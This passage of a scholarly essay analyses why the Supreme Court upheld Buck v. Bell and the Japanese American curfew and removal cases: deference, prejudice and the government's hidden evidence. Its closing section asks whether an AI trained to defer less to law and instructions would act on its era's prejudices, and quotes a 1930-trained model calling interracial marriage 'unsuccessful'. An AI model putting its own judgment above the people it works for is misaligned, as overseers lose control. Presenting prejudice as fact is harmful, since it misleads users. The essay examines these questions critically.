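Justl also applies his test unevenly. He counts *Korematsu* as a case of means deference because the Court accepted the Army's choice once it did not look plainly unfounded. The Court accepted the Army's view of the threat on the same basis, in nearly the same words, but he counts that as independent judgment.

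Reasonableness review can be demanding if the judge insists on good evidence, but Stone did not. He wrote that some of the language schools were "generally believed" to spread propaganda, and did not ask how many of their graduates had ever done anything disloyal. He had no official count of people with dual citizenship, but wrote that "there is ground for the belief that the number is large."

In his opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Korematsu*, Justice Hugo Black promised "the most rigid scrutiny" of any law that burdens a single racial group. He then wrote that only "apprehension by the proper military authorities of the gravest imminent danger" could justify a curfew or an exclusion. Read literally, this standard depends on whether the military feared such danger, and Black explained the exclusion in the same terms. He wrote that the authorities "feared" an invasion, "felt constrained"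 to take precautions and "decided" that the situation was urgent, and that Congress had confidence in them.

Black added facts of his own, noting that about five thousand American citizens of Japanese ancestry had refused to swear unqualified allegiance to the United States and that several thousand people had asked to go to Japan. Justl relies on this passage as evidence of independent review. But Black presented the refusals as confirmation from investigations made after the removal, so they can't have been a reason for ordering it. One of his sources was DeWitt's own *Final Report*.

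In *Denying Prejudice* (2004), the law professor Jerry Kang explains why the numbers were misleading. Officials had put the loyalty questions to people already confined in camps. Some suspected a trick, because agreeing to give up allegiance to the Japanese Emperor might seem to admit having had it. Officials also asked men whether they would serve in combat wherever the Army sent them, and some refused because they would have had to leave elderly parents in the camps. A judge making his own inquiry would have wanted to know this. Black seems to have agreed with the Army without checking its claims, a possibility that neither Rostow nor Justl leaves much room for.

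Justice William O. Douglas, who joined the majority in both cases, was more open about deferring. In his separate opinion in *Hirabayashi*, he wrote that the Court had to assume the military had acted in good faith, and that judges "cannot possibly know all the facts" behind its decision and could not judge what the moment required. Once the orders had some relation to preventing espionage and sabotage, he wrote, "our task is at an end." This fits Justl's definition of perception deference.

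Rostow was therefore more accurate about the standard the justices applied. Justl's better point is that some of them appear to have believed the Army. The clearest evidence is what Stone wrote about ancestry.

### What the Court inferred from ancestry

In a few sentences of *Hirabayashi*, Stone asserted the danger himself rather than reporting what others could have thought. The mere fact that Japan was the power threatening the coast, he wrote, "set these citizens apart from others who have no particular associations with Japan." He added that the Court could not ignore a fact "demonstrated by experience," that residents with ethnic ties to an invader may be more dangerous than others, but he did not say what experience he meant.

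The same reasoning would have applied to Americans of German and Italian descent, at least on the East Coast, but the Army imposed no curfew on them as a group. Officials could assess people individually when they wanted to. Kang describes congressional hearings in early 1942 at which the chairman encouraged testimony about the honesty of Joe DiMaggio's Italian parents. That October, the military lifted its curfew and travel restrictions on Italian aliens, while American citizens of Japanese ancestry remained in camps.

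Stone's least defensible inference was that discrimination might well have increased the isolation of people of Japanese ancestry and their attachment to Japan. In a footnote, he listed restrictions such as the bar on Japanese immigrants becoming citizens and state laws limiting where they could own land and whom they could marry. The government's lawyers had suggested the inference while admitting that the question allowed no precise answer. The Court thus treated past mistreatment as grounds for more. It had approved some of that mistreatment itself, ruling in 1922 that Japanese immigrants were ineligible for citizenship and upholding the land laws.

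The justices had heard the objection, but Stone did not reply to it. The Japanese American Citizens League warned in its brief of "a treadmill of intolerance from which there is no escape." Lawyers for Minoru Yasui, whose curfew case the Court decided the same day, predicted that officials might one day call Japanese Americans unassimilated because the government had locked them up during the war.

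People who have suffered discrimination may resent it, and a judge can notice this without disliking them. But Stone considered the possibility only as a reason for the curfew. Kang thinks prejudice usually works this way. He argues that people sort one another into racial categories that carry associations, often without conscious hostility, and that the main association with Japanese Americans was of being permanently foreign. This would account for Black's claim that the Army had excluded Korematsu because the country was at war with Japan, and not out of "hostility to him or his race," since the war explains excluding an American from California only if he somehow belongs to the other side.

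Kang's theory draws on psychological research from decades later, and nobody can test it on the justices of 1943. But it allows that Black could have sincerely believed what he wrote, that he had no doubt most Japanese Americans were loyal, and still found it natural to treat all of them as suspects.

The shared-prejudice explanation fits Douglas less well. He wrote that loyalty "is a matter of mind and of heart not of race," and that detaining people for their ancestry was different from detaining them for a good reason. He still voted to uphold the curfew and voted with the majority in *Korematsu*. Taken at his word, he rejected the premise of the policy and deferred anyway, which only the deference explanation can account for. That reading is uncertain because he was willing to treat a whole group as suspect "whatever the ultimate percentage" of disloyal people in it, and it is hard to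 imagine him writing that about German Americans.

### The three dissenters in *Korematsu*

Justices Frank Murphy, Owen Roberts and Robert Jackson all voted to uphold the curfew in 1943 and then voted for Korematsu in 1944, each for a different reason.

Kang reports that Murphy drafted his *Hirabayashi* opinion as a dissent and turned it into a concurrence after Felix Frankfurter pressed him. In *Korematsu*, Murphy accepted that the fear of invasion had been real but rejected DeWitt's reasons. DeWitt's report called Japanese Americans "subversive" and an "enemy race" and complained of their language schools and "emperor worshipping ceremonies." Murphy replied that these were racial and sociological opinions, "not ordinarily within the realm of expert military judgment," and that experts who had studied such matters had largely discredited them.

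A judge could have accepted the usual argument for deference, that generals know more about war than judges do, and still have rejected most of DeWitt's case. Most of it concerned subjects such as religion and child-rearing, on which nobody thought DeWitt knew more than a judge. Murphy's dissent shows that the other justices knew about DeWitt's language when they ruled. They either found it less damning than Murphy did or thought it was not their business.

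Roberts hardly discussed DeWitt's motives. He listed by date the orders that barred Korematsu from both leaving the area and staying in it. After noon on May 9, 1942, the only place Korematsu could legally be was an assembly center, which Roberts called "a euphemism for a prison." Roberts called the orders "a cleverly devised trap" because he thought the Army had designed them so that Korematsu could obey both only by submitting to imprisonment.

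Black had treated the case as a temporary exclusion from a danger zone. Roberts said he might agree with the majority if that were what had happened, and he compared such an exclusion to firemen closing off a street. But he objected that the majority had decided a hypothetical case. He also wrote in a footnote that no statement by a commander could stop judges from asking whether an emergency had existed and whether it continued.

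Roberts was not inclined to dismiss the threat. He had led the official inquiry into Pearl Harbor, which concluded in January 1942 that espionage in Hawaii had helped the attackers. He didn't need to revise that opinion, or think better of Japanese Americans than his colleagues did, to see that the orders put loyal citizens in prison. His vote is good evidence that looking closely at the government's actions could change a justice's vote even if he shared its fears.

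Jackson's position fits neither explanation well. He doubted that courts could review military decisions effectively and did not ask them to interfere with the Army. But he would not let the government use a criminal court to enforce the exclusion. If judges could not hold military measures to the Constitution, he wrote, he would not "distort the Constitution to approve all that the military may deem expedient."

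Jackson thought that a military order lasts only as long as the emergency, but that once a court finds it constitutional, the principle stays in the law. In a line that FindLaw quotes, he said the principle "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any official with a plausible claim of urgent need. He thought this had already happened with *Hirabayashi*. Stone had insisted in that case that the Court was ruling only on a curfew, but eighteen months later Black cited the ruling to justify removing people from their homes.

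Jackson was at least as skeptical as Frankfurter about a judge's ability to assess military needs, yet he dissented in Korematsu while Frankfurter voted to uphold the conviction. A justice could therefore decline to second-guess DeWitt without upholding the conviction. The majority's doubts about their own competence do not explain why they chose to give the exclusion order the Court's approval.

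### German Americans under the same war power

Commanders in the East also used Executive Order 9066 to exclude some people of German origin. Two of the people excluded won their cases in federal trial courts in 1943.

In *Ebel v. Drum*, a judge in Massachusetts read *Hirabayashi* to mean that courts should probably not second-guess the military's choice of measures, and he accepted that. But he held that by April 1943, when the Army applied its order to Maximilian Ebel, it had no "reasonable and substantial basis" for believing that the danger of espionage and sabotage on the East Coast was real and imminent. In *Schueller v. Drum*, a judge in Philadelphia also ruled for a naturalized citizen from Germany.

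The Massachusetts judge used a reasonableness test, as Stone had, and the government failed it, so the test did not force judges to believe the military. The comparison is awkward for Justl's theory because he puts *Ebel* and *Korematsu* at about the same point on his graph, with little deference on the threat and a great deal on the means, even though the German American won and the Japanese American lost. If those placements are right, deference can't account for the different outcomes, and race becomes a much more likely explanation.

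The cases differed in more than race. Ebel's order came a year after the West Coast exclusions, when an attack on the United States was far less likely, and the judge relied on that reduced threat. The Army had singled Ebel out, so a ruling for him affected one man, while a ruling for Korematsu would have called into question the removal of more than 100,000 people. Different judges also decided the cases. Still, the cases weaken the claim that courts stop reviewing military decisions in wartime.

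The government's choices are the better evidence of unequal treatment. It considered people of German descent individually but treated people of Japanese descent as a group, so judges in the German cases had a particular person's conduct to consider. In Hirabayashi's case, the trial court struck out his claim to be loyal, and Justice Douglas approved because having to argue the question of loyalty before acting might paralyze the military.

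### *Endo* and the uses of procedure

The government had conceded that Mitsuye Endo was loyal but claimed it could hold her until she followed its procedures for leaving. In *Endo*, the Court rejected that claim without having to disagree with the government about whether she was dangerous. Justl therefore gives the justices too much credit in considering *Endo* another case in which they judged the threat for themselves, this time rejecting the government's view.

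Kang argues instead that the Court used procedural techniques to avoid both interfering with the internment and officially approving the detention of loyal citizens. The most important technique was to divide a single program into curfew, removal and detention, and to rule on one piece at a time.

In *Hirabayashi*, Chief Justice Stone used the concurrent sentences to avoid ruling on the removal, because he feared that such a ruling would open the whole program to challenge. Neither side had argued that the concurrent sentences mattered. The trial judge had first imposed two shorter consecutive sentences, and replaced them with longer concurrent ones only because Hirabayashi wanted at least ninety days, which would let him work outdoors in a road camp.

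The Court could have decided Korematsu's case at the same time as the curfew case, but it sent the case back to the court of appeals and did not rule for another year and a half. By then the curfew decision was a precedent. Kang quotes Stone telling his colleagues in conference, "If you can do it for curfew you can do it for exclusion." Black then separated exclusion from detention by observing that some people who reported to assembly centers had not gone on to the camps. But the government's brief had conceded that Korematsu would have been detained for an unknown length of time if he had obeyed.

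In *Endo* the justices could no longer avoid ruling on the camps, so they held that nobody had authorized the War Relocation Authority to detain a loyal citizen. Roberts, who agreed that Endo should go free, accused the majority of hiding its head in the sand, since Congress had paid for the camps every year after receiving full reports on them. Kang (2004), in *Watching the Watchers*, contrasts this with *Hirabayashi*, where the Court readily found that the same executive order and statute authorized a curfew, although they did not mention one either.

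The timing was also convenient for the government. Douglas had circulated his opinion by November 8, 1944, and complained to Stone three weeks later that delay was "compounding the wrong." The Court released it on Monday, December 18. The War Department had lifted its exclusion orders the day before, probably because Frankfurter had tipped it off.

One could defend all this as judicial modesty, since courts that decide no more than they must leave difficult questions to elected officials, who are accountable to voters. Kang replies that if the justices had wanted accountability, they could have held in 1943 that nobody had clearly authorized a curfew on citizens, and Congress would have had to vote for one openly. Instead, they waited until such a ruling could embarrass only a minor agency. Patrick Gudridge, a law professor, sees the division of the cases as less sinister, because it limited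 the harm of *Korematsu* to the few people the government had prosecuted for violating the orders. But dividing the cases also let the Court treat the removal as authorized and the detention as somebody's mistake, which would have been much harder if it had considered them together.

Kang's history complicates both explanations. Justices who simply deferred, or who were untroubled by the camps, would have had little need for such careful avoidance. They seem to have been uneasy about what the government was doing but unwilling to stop it. Protecting Roosevelt and the Court's reputation may have been a separate motive. Still, Douglas said in 1962 that he had wanted to free Endo on constitutional grounds but could not get a majority, because Black, Frankfurter and Stone were "very clear" that her detention was not unconstitutional. If he remembered correctly, three justices would have let the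 government hold a citizen whom it admitted was loyal. Neither ignorance of military secrets nor a belief that Endo herself was a threat can explain their position.

### Does war itself change how judges rule?

In *Duncan v. Kahanamoku* (1946), the Court considered martial law in Hawaii, where military tribunals had replaced the ordinary criminal courts after Pearl Harbor. One tribunal had convicted Lloyd Duncan, a civilian shipfitter, of fighting with two Marine guards, and another had convicted a stockbroker of embezzlement. The Court freed both men by six votes to two. Black wrote that Congress had not meant to let the Army take over from working courts. In a separate opinion, Murphy condemned the government for citing Hawaii's mixed population as a reason for military trials.

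Black, Douglas, Stone, Stanley Reed and Wiley Rutledge had all voted against Korematsu. In *Duncan* they voted against the military, in a place that Japan had actually attacked, for men who were not Japanese American. This seems to count against the idea that they deferred to generals on principle. But the war had been over for six months and they could rule for Duncan by interpreting a statute, so opposing the military no longer risked much, as in *Endo*.

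Frankfurter dissented in *Duncan*, joining an opinion that would have given the Army more discretion. His votes are easier to explain by deference than any other justice's, because he trusted the military both to remove Japanese Americans and to try the civilian shipfitter in *Duncan*.

Robert Pushaw, a law professor who defends wartime deference, thinks judges decide such cases without a fixed rule. In *Defending Deference* (2004), which Justl quotes, he writes that they need room for a "sophisticated legal and political calculus" suited to each set of facts. He writes elsewhere that deference to the executive "ebbs and flows," which describes the wartime rulings well. The justices upheld a curfew and a removal dating from the months when Japan was winning, released Endo when the danger had passed and Roosevelt had been reelected, and condemned military trials after the war. But Pushaw's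 account does not fully explain *Korematsu*, because a political calculation includes estimating how much the losing side's suffering matters. Kang argues that the justices discounted the suffering of Japanese Americans because they saw them as outsiders.

*The Supreme Court During Crisis* (2005), by the political scientists Lee Epstein, Daniel Ho, Gary King and Jeffrey Segal, compares the Supreme Court's wartime decisions on civil rights and liberties with its decisions in otherwise similar peacetime cases. It covers about six decades, beginning in 1941. The Court was substantially more likely to rule against people claiming rights while the country was at war. To the researchers' surprise, this effect appeared only in cases unrelated to the war, such as ordinary criminal appeals. In cases about the war itself, they could not rule out that the war had no effect.

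If judges mainly deferred to military expertise, the effect should have been strongest in the war cases, where the government could claim that expertise. The finding suggests instead that war makes judges less sympathetic to rights claims in general. The result for the war cases themselves is less certain, because there are few of them and few peacetime cases are comparable. *Korematsu*, for example, concerned the removal of over 100,000 people from the West Coast, and no peacetime case is a close enough match for a statistical comparison.

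### *Korematsu* in later courts

In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a presidential order restricting entry from several countries, most with Muslim majorities. The challengers pointed to Donald Trump's campaign promise to keep Muslims out. Chief Justice John Roberts considered such statements but mainly asked whether the policy was plausibly related to national security, and held that it was. He stressed that courts should interfere little with a President's judgment on national security.

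In the same opinion, Roberts wrote that *Korematsu* was "gravely wrong the day it was decided" and, borrowing Jackson's words, that it had no place in law under the Constitution. He condemned the forcible removal of citizens to camps explicitly because of their race, but not the habit of accepting an official's account of a threat. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that this habit was the error in 1944, and she accused the majority of repeating it by accepting a vague claim of danger in support of a policy rooted in hostility to a group. They disagreed about why *Korematsu* was wrong. If the fault was racism, a court can renounce the ruling and keep deferring, but if the justices erred by not testing the government's claims, renouncing it ought to change how courts review the next emergency.

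The question arose again in April 2025, in *Trump v. J.G.G.* The President had invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport Venezuelans whom officials accused of belonging to a gang, claiming that the gang was invading the country. A trial judge had temporarily blocked the deportations. The Supreme Court lifted his orders by five to four, holding that the detainees should have filed habeas petitions in the districts where the government held them. It did not rule on whether there was an invasion, but it said that the detainees must get notice and a chance to challenge their removal. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, objecting that the majority had acted hastily on its emergency docket, without full briefing or argument. She wrote that when the Court went wrong in *Korematsu*, it at least left a record so that posterity could see how.

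## Facts that were withheld or never tested

The records behind *Korematsu* and *Buck* were both partly false. Officials hid evidence from the Supreme Court in the wartime cases. Carrie Buck's lawyer never presented the evidence that would have helped her, though it was easy to find.

### Carrie Buck's lawyer

Many writers had noticed that Irving Whitehead defended Buck badly. Lombardo (1985), in *Three Generations, No Imbeciles*, concluded from private letters and the minutes of Virginia's hospital boards that Whitehead lost on purpose.

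Whitehead and Aubrey Strode, the opposing lawyer, had grown up on neighboring farms and stayed friends for life. Whitehead had also sat on the first board of the colony that held Buck, which chose Albert Priddy as superintendent, and he had approved Priddy's requests to sterilize patients. Two months before Buck arrived, the colony opened a building named after Whitehead. Six days before her trial, Strode recommended him for a government job.

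Priddy wanted a court ruling because his earlier sterilizations had led to a lawsuit. He had sterilized women before any Virginia law allowed it, giving medical reasons, and one of them, Willie Mallory, sued him. A jury sided with Priddy in 1918, but the judge reportedly warned him to stop until the law changed. After Virginia passed its law in 1924, Priddy had eighteen patients ready for surgery, and he asked the board to arrange a test case before he operated on any of them. He died before the trial court ruled, so the case is named for his successor, John Bell.

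At the trial in November 1924, Strode presented eleven witnesses and a written statement from Harry Laughlin. Whitehead called nobody. Seven of the eleven had never met Buck or would not give an opinion on her mental condition. Laughlin had never examined her and relied on what Priddy had mailed him, including the remark that her family belonged to the "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class of anti-social whites of the South."

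Whitehead could have answered much of this with local records:

| | What Virginia presented | What Lombardo found |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Buck, Carrie's mother | Priddy gave her a mental age of nearly eight and said that her husband had divorced her for infidelity. | Few records of her life survive, and the local ones contain no divorce. |
| Carrie Buck | Priddy gave her a mental age of nine and accused her of "immorality, prostitution, and untruthfulness." | She reached the sixth grade in five years. The year before she left school, a teacher rated her conduct and lessons "very good." |
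| Vivian, Carrie's daughter | A Red Cross social worker thought her "not quite normal" at seven months. | She made her school's honor roll and died of an infectious disease at eight. |

Buck's foster parents also had a motive to send her away. Lombardo, who interviewed Buck in 1982, writes that committing her hid her rape by their nephew and protected the family's reputation. At the commitment hearing they described her as peculiar from birth, although they took her in only when she was three or four. They later told Priddy that they would gladly have her back once he had sterilized her. Whitehead never called them as witnesses.

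The colony's minutes for December 1925 are much harder to explain innocently than the friendship between Whitehead and Strode, which proves little because they were lawyers from the same county. Just after Virginia's highest court ruled against Buck, Whitehead went with Strode to the board of the institution he was supposed to be opposing. They advised its members that the case was "in admirable shape" for the U.S. Supreme Court and that they could not hope for a better one.

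Whitehead did eventually make reasonable legal arguments. His brief to the Virginia court was eight pages long, compared with Strode's forty-four, but his brief to the U.S. Supreme Court was better and included the equal protection claim that had won most of the earlier sterilization cases. The justices therefore heard the legal arguments that favored Buck, but not the facts.

### What the justices could have noticed in *Buck*

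The trial transcript shows that Holmes's line about "three generations of imbeciles" was wrong even on Virginia's own evidence. The mental ages Priddy gave for Carrie and Emma Buck made them "morons" on the scale he used, a category above "imbeciles," and nobody at the trial called either of them an imbecile. The mistake made no legal difference, because the statute also covered the "feeble-minded." But it suggests that Holmes had not read the testimony closely or didn't care about the distinction.

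Even without knowing any genetics, a justice who read the transcript could also have found it odd that the third generation was a baby and that the defense had called no witnesses in a case about whether a young woman was mentally defective.

Lombardo thinks an honest lawyer might have saved Buck and brought down the statute too. The first outcome is more plausible. As Larson argues, a trial judge who heard the facts could have spared her, but not necessarily by ruling on the statute. Priddy had seventeen other patients waiting, so Strode could have started again with someone whose disability nobody disputed, and Holmes could have reused most of his opinion. To defeat the statute, a lawyer would have had to attack the theory of heredity behind it, as Frank Osborn's lawyers did in New York.

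Whitehead attacked the theory only after he had lost. In a petition for rehearing, he told the justices that competent medical and sociological authorities all over the country denied the benefits of sterilization. He also objected that vaccination was no precedent for permanent mutilation. The Court denied the petition on October 10, 1927, and Bell operated nine days later.

This was the closest the justices came to reconsidering *Buck* with better information, and they declined. Their refusal is weak evidence of how they would have ruled on a full record, since courts seldom reopen a case for arguments a lawyer could have made earlier. Still, the justices Taft had described as troubled now had a respectable reason to hesitate.

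### What the government hid from the wartime Court

In the early 1980s, Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher for the federal commission on the internment, and the historian Peter Irons found documents the government had kept from the Supreme Court. The most important was the original version of General DeWitt's report on the removal. Judge Schroeder (1987) traced what happened to it in *Hirabayashi v. US*.

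DeWitt sent the report to Washington on April 15, 1943, while Gordon Hirabayashi's case was before the Supreme Court. He wrote that nobody could safely separate loyal Japanese Americans from disloyal ones, the "sheep from the goats," and that the reason was "not that there was insufficient time."

DeWitt's original report contradicted what the government's lawyers were telling the justices, which was that the Army had treated Japanese Americans as a group because the emergency left no time for individual hearings. The War Department suggested about fifty-five changes to the report. DeWitt resisted at first and then gave in. The new version left out his sentence about time and added that "time was of the essence." The Court upheld the curfew on June 21. Eight days later, an officer certified that he had watched the drafts and proofs of the original burn, but one copy survived.

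The Justice Department's lawyers never saw the original, but their department also withheld evidence. Lieutenant Commander Kenneth Ringle, an expert on Japan in the Office of Naval Intelligence, had reported in January 1942 that the danger was greatly exaggerated. According to Kang, Ringle's office put the number of potentially disloyal people at fewer than 3,500, most of them already in custody. Ringle also thought officials could judge people individually without much delay. The government's brief in *Hirabayashi* did not mention him. Edward Ennis, who was helping to write it, had warned Solicitor General Charles Fahy, the government's chief advocate before the Court, that staying silent about Ringle's views "might approximate the suppression of evidence."

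DeWitt's revised report, which the War Department released in January 1944, also accused Japanese Americans of sending illegal radio messages and signaling to ships from the shore. J. Edgar Hoover wrote that the FBI had no information of any such activity. The Federal Communications Commission had investigated the reports of suspicious radio traffic and found nothing illegitimate. It complained that the Army had mistaken broadcasts from Japan for transmissions from California. Both replies reached the Justice Department in early 1944, before the Supreme Court heard *Korematsu*.

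Ennis and his colleague John Burling wanted to warn the Court in a footnote. In their draft, they acknowledged that DeWitt's account conflicted with "information in the possession of the Department of Justice." Fahy weakened this to a conflict with the department's "views." Then the War Department intervened, and the government stopped the presses that were printing the brief. In the final footnote, the government said only that it relied on DeWitt's report for statistics, later events, and facts that the brief set out, without mentioning any conflict. Ennis had protested in a memo that it was unfair to a racial minority to let "these lies" stand in an official publication.

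### How the convictions fell

In 1983 Fred Korematsu, Hirabayashi and Minoru Yasui asked federal courts for a writ of *coram nobis*, which lets a judge reopen a criminal conviction because of a fundamental error of fact, even after the person has served the sentence. The government offered to have the convictions set aside if the judges made no findings about its conduct. Yasui's judge agreed, and Yasui died before he could get that decision reversed.

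In *Korematsu v. U.S.*, Judge Patel (1984) found that the government had "knowingly withheld information" about military necessity and had given the courts "a selective record." She vacated Korematsu's conviction but wrote that nobody could now determine whether a fuller record would have led to a different decision. Because a writ of *coram nobis* corrects errors of fact, not law, she could not overturn the Supreme Court's ruling as a precedent.

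Hirabayashi got a full hearing, at which Ennis testified. The trial judge vacated his conviction for failing to report for removal but left the curfew conviction in place, because he thought the wartime justices would have upheld such a mild restriction anyway. On appeal in 1987, the Ninth Circuit ordered both vacated. Schroeder noted that the government had used the same military-necessity argument to defend both the curfew and the removal. She thought the truth about DeWitt's reasons would probably have "profoundly and materially affected" the Supreme Court's reasoning.

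Congress had meanwhile received the findings of the federal Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, which held twenty days of hearings and heard more than 750 witnesses. *Personal Justice Denied*, the commission's report, dated December 1982 and issued the following year, rejected the claim of military necessity and blamed race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership. The commissioners wrote that the Supreme Court majority in *Korematsu* had avoided any careful review of the facts by deferring to the military, and that the justices would have found "nothing there" if they had looked hard.

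The Justice Department did not publicly admit its part in misleading the Court until May 2011, although the courts had established most of the facts in the 1980s. In *Confession of Error*, Acting Solicitor General Neal Katyal wrote that Fahy, who had led the same office, kept Ringle's report and the findings on radio transmissions from the Court. He also criticized Fahy for relying on generalizations, such as the claim that "racial solidarity" motivated Japanese Americans.

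### Would the truth have changed the votes?

During Hirabayashi's appeal, the government agreed that DeWitt had acted on his own racist views and had never judged that time was short. It argued that the wartime justices should have known this from the material in front of them, so they would have ruled the same way even if nobody had hidden anything. This defense cleared the government's lawyers of changing the result, but only by making the justices look worse.

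Schroeder was not persuaded. In 1943, the evidence of DeWitt's racism had been mainly a newspaper clipping, supplied by Hirabayashi's lawyers, in which DeWitt said it made no difference whether a Japanese person was "theoretically a citizen." The Solicitor General had told the Court something different, and justices traditionally give "special credence" to the Solicitor General's statements.

Kang thinks the judges of the 1980s were too lenient toward the judiciary. He calls it "nonsense" that dishonest officials simply duped the wartime Court. Justl also argues that the justices could have ruled differently, however distorted the record was.

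In *Hirabayashi*, the government conceded in its brief that the record lacked "any comprehensive account of the facts" behind the orders. It asked the justices to fill the gap by judicial notice, which means accepting facts without testimony because they are widely known or appear in reliable sources. Earlier, when the Ninth Circuit sent the case to the Supreme Court, Judge William Denman complained that his colleagues were leaving out the government's important concession that it had not indicted a single Japanese American for espionage or sabotage.

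By the time of *Korematsu*, the justices could also read DeWitt's recommendation of February 1942, which he had included in the published report. In it he wrote of American-born citizens that "the racial strains are undiluted" and called the absence of sabotage "a disturbing and confirming indication" that sabotage would come. On that reasoning, no behavior by Japanese Americans could have counted in their favor. A skeptical judge could have seen this flaw without Ringle's report and sent the case back for a trial on the Army's reasons, as Rostow recommended in 1945. Korematsu's lawyers could then have questioned DeWitt under oath.

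Justl goes further, arguing that the concealment is irrelevant to whether the justices deferred, because deference depends only on what they did with the facts they had. He is right about what deference means, but the concealment still matters to whether deference caused the result. Justices willing to accept any reasonable military judgment might have balked if they had learned that the general had not made the judgment his lawyers described.

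Felix Frankfurter came close to testing DeWitt's motives at the oral argument in *Korematsu*. He asked Fahy to imagine a commander who saw no danger from Japanese Americans but used the war as an excuse to act on his hostility to them. Fahy agreed that an order from such a commander would be invalid, but denied that DeWitt's report revealed anything of the kind. Even Frankfurter, the justice most inclined to defer, recognized a limit to deference.

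I am less sure that the original report would have crossed that line. DeWitt still claimed to fear disloyal people but thought nobody could identify them, and Frankfurter might have accepted that as a mistaken military opinion. I find Patel's refusal to guess more convincing than Schroeder's prediction, although only two of the six majority votes in *Korematsu* needed to change.

The best evidence from inside the Court is William O. Douglas's memoir, published in 1980, before the researchers found the hidden documents. He wrote that the military's case "was not much of an argument" but had persuaded most of the justices, including him. He had written a separate opinion accepting the removal but not the camps, and withdrew it after Hugo Black and Frankfurter urged him not to publish. He regretted this, and thought some of the injustices might not have happened if the Court had not followed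 the Pentagon "so literally."

Douglas misremembered Wiley Rutledge as a dissenter, when Rutledge had voted with the majority. But Douglas blamed himself for deferring to the generals and to his senior colleagues, and he did so before he could have known how useful the excuse of having been deceived would become.

### How each cause protects a bad record

Deference makes a court easy to deceive because judges who ask only whether officials had reasonable grounds depend on those officials to say what the grounds were. Officials who know the test can write their reasons to fit it, as happened when DeWitt's report was revised. He had originally claimed that nobody could sort loyal people from disloyal ones. Courts decide that kind of question all the time, as Hirabayashi's trial judge observed in 1986. The revised report relied instead on urgency, a subject on which judges usually trust generals.

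Judges who do not defer to a legislature can also be misled. In 1927, a justice who gave Virginia's legislature no benefit of the doubt would still have found only Virginia's witnesses in the transcript. Independent judgment would have helped Buck only if it had made the justices suspicious enough to ask for more evidence.

Prejudice makes a false record look plausible. A judge who already believed that poor unmarried mothers passed on mental defects had little reason to question a stranger's opinion of a seven-month-old. Someone who thought that ancestry tied people to Japan could find DeWitt's reasoning about the absence of sabotage prudent. Prejudice had also shaped the evidence before it reached any court, because Priddy and DeWitt, who supplied much of it, were prejudiced themselves.

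The War Department would have had less reason to rewrite DeWitt's report and burn the drafts if it had been sure that the Court would approve the removal whatever the facts. Its officials had other motives, such as avoiding public embarrassment, and cautious officials would guard against even a small risk of losing. But they evidently thought that DeWitt's real reasoning could damage the government's case, and they knew the justices better than we do. This is some evidence against the idea that deference or prejudice had settled the wartime cases in advance.

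*Buck* gives less reason to hope that fuller disclosure would have changed the ruling. Nobody hid Priddy's testimony about mental ages or the baby's age, yet eight of the nine justices supported an opinion that declared, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough."

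## Whether a less deferential AI would inherit its era's prejudices

Developers can train an AI system to follow the law and its instructions even when its own moral judgment disagrees, or to defer less and give that judgment more weight. Anyone who blames deference for *Buck* and *Korematsu* has a reason to prefer a less deferential AI, but if shared prejudice caused those rulings, such an AI might do no better, because its own judgment could reflect the prejudices of its era.

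### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the argument for doubt runs as follows:

1. The judges in *Buck* and *Korematsu* went wrong because of what they believed about heredity and ancestry, and they would have gone wrong without deferring to anyone.
2. An AI gets its moral views from the writing of its era and from the people who train it.
3. That writing and those people carry the era's prejudices.
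4. Making the AI less deferential gives its views more influence without correcting them.
5. A less deferential AI would therefore act on its era's prejudices more freely.

History only partly supports the premise that the judges shared their era's prejudices. In support of it, four justices who refused to defer to lawmakers on ticket prices voted nine weeks later to uphold Virginia's sterilization law. But Justice Clark of Michigan upheld his state's sterilization law even though he doubted the science, and judges in seven states had refused to uphold such laws.

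Making an AI less deferential doesn't directly change its views, almost by definition, but it can change them indirectly. A judge who can't rely on the legislature has to examine the evidence, which can change the judge's mind. An AI that had to reach its own view of Carrie Buck's case might have asked for her school reports. But its trainers would have had to make it inquisitive as well as independent, since giving a system more discretion doesn't guarantee that it will investigate.

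Researchers have begun to build historical language models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date. They can use these models to test the claims about where an AI's views come from.

### Moral verdicts from a 1930 model

One such model is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie* as the largest they know of. It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. It was trained on English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law.

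In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared talkie with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on twelve moral questions, including contraception, the death penalty, same-sex relations and women in high office. They took the questions from old Gallup polls and the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion study, and turned each into an unfinished sentence. For example, a 1936 question about working wives became a statement about a married woman who takes a job although her husband earns enough for both of them, with a blank for the judgment. Each model filled the blank with one word and gave a reason in at most twelve words. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, the researchers drew 25 answers per question. When choosing one answer to represent each model, they gave priority to the side it took most often.

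The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve questions. Talkie's answer on marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage." This sounds like a report on how such marriages turn out, so someone who relied on the model for advice could mistake it for knowledge. Virginia's case against Buck likewise presented a judgment about a kind of person as a fact about heredity.

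The contrast between the models is partly a product of the method. Of GPT-5.5's 300 initial answers, 94 took no side and commented on the question instead, so the researchers restricted it to two choices. This lends some support to the fourth step of the argument, because it suggests that how readily a model takes a side is separate from which side it takes. The researchers also picked the candidate questions from the General Social Survey by how far public opinion had moved since each was first asked. Questions chosen that way tend to divide an old model from a new one, so the result of ten out of twelve is weak evidence of how often the two would disagree in general.

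It is also unclear how well talkie's verdicts match what people thought in 1930, although talkie clearly gives moral verdicts that a modern model doesn't. Talkie sided with the majority in the oldest available poll on five of the eight Gallup questions. Coin tosses would match at least five about 36 percent of the time. The polls date from 1936 or later, some from the 1960s, so Yakura and colleagues treat the comparison as a check on the model's "voice" and not as a test against 1930 opinion.

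The main experiment in the same work randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to interact with one of the two models, and asked them before and after how much people a century ago had valued being kind and honest. On average, those who used talkie stopped rating the past above the present, while those who used GPT-5.5 hardly changed. This result is about the beliefs of people living now and is not evidence of where a model's values come from.

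### Prejudice in other models

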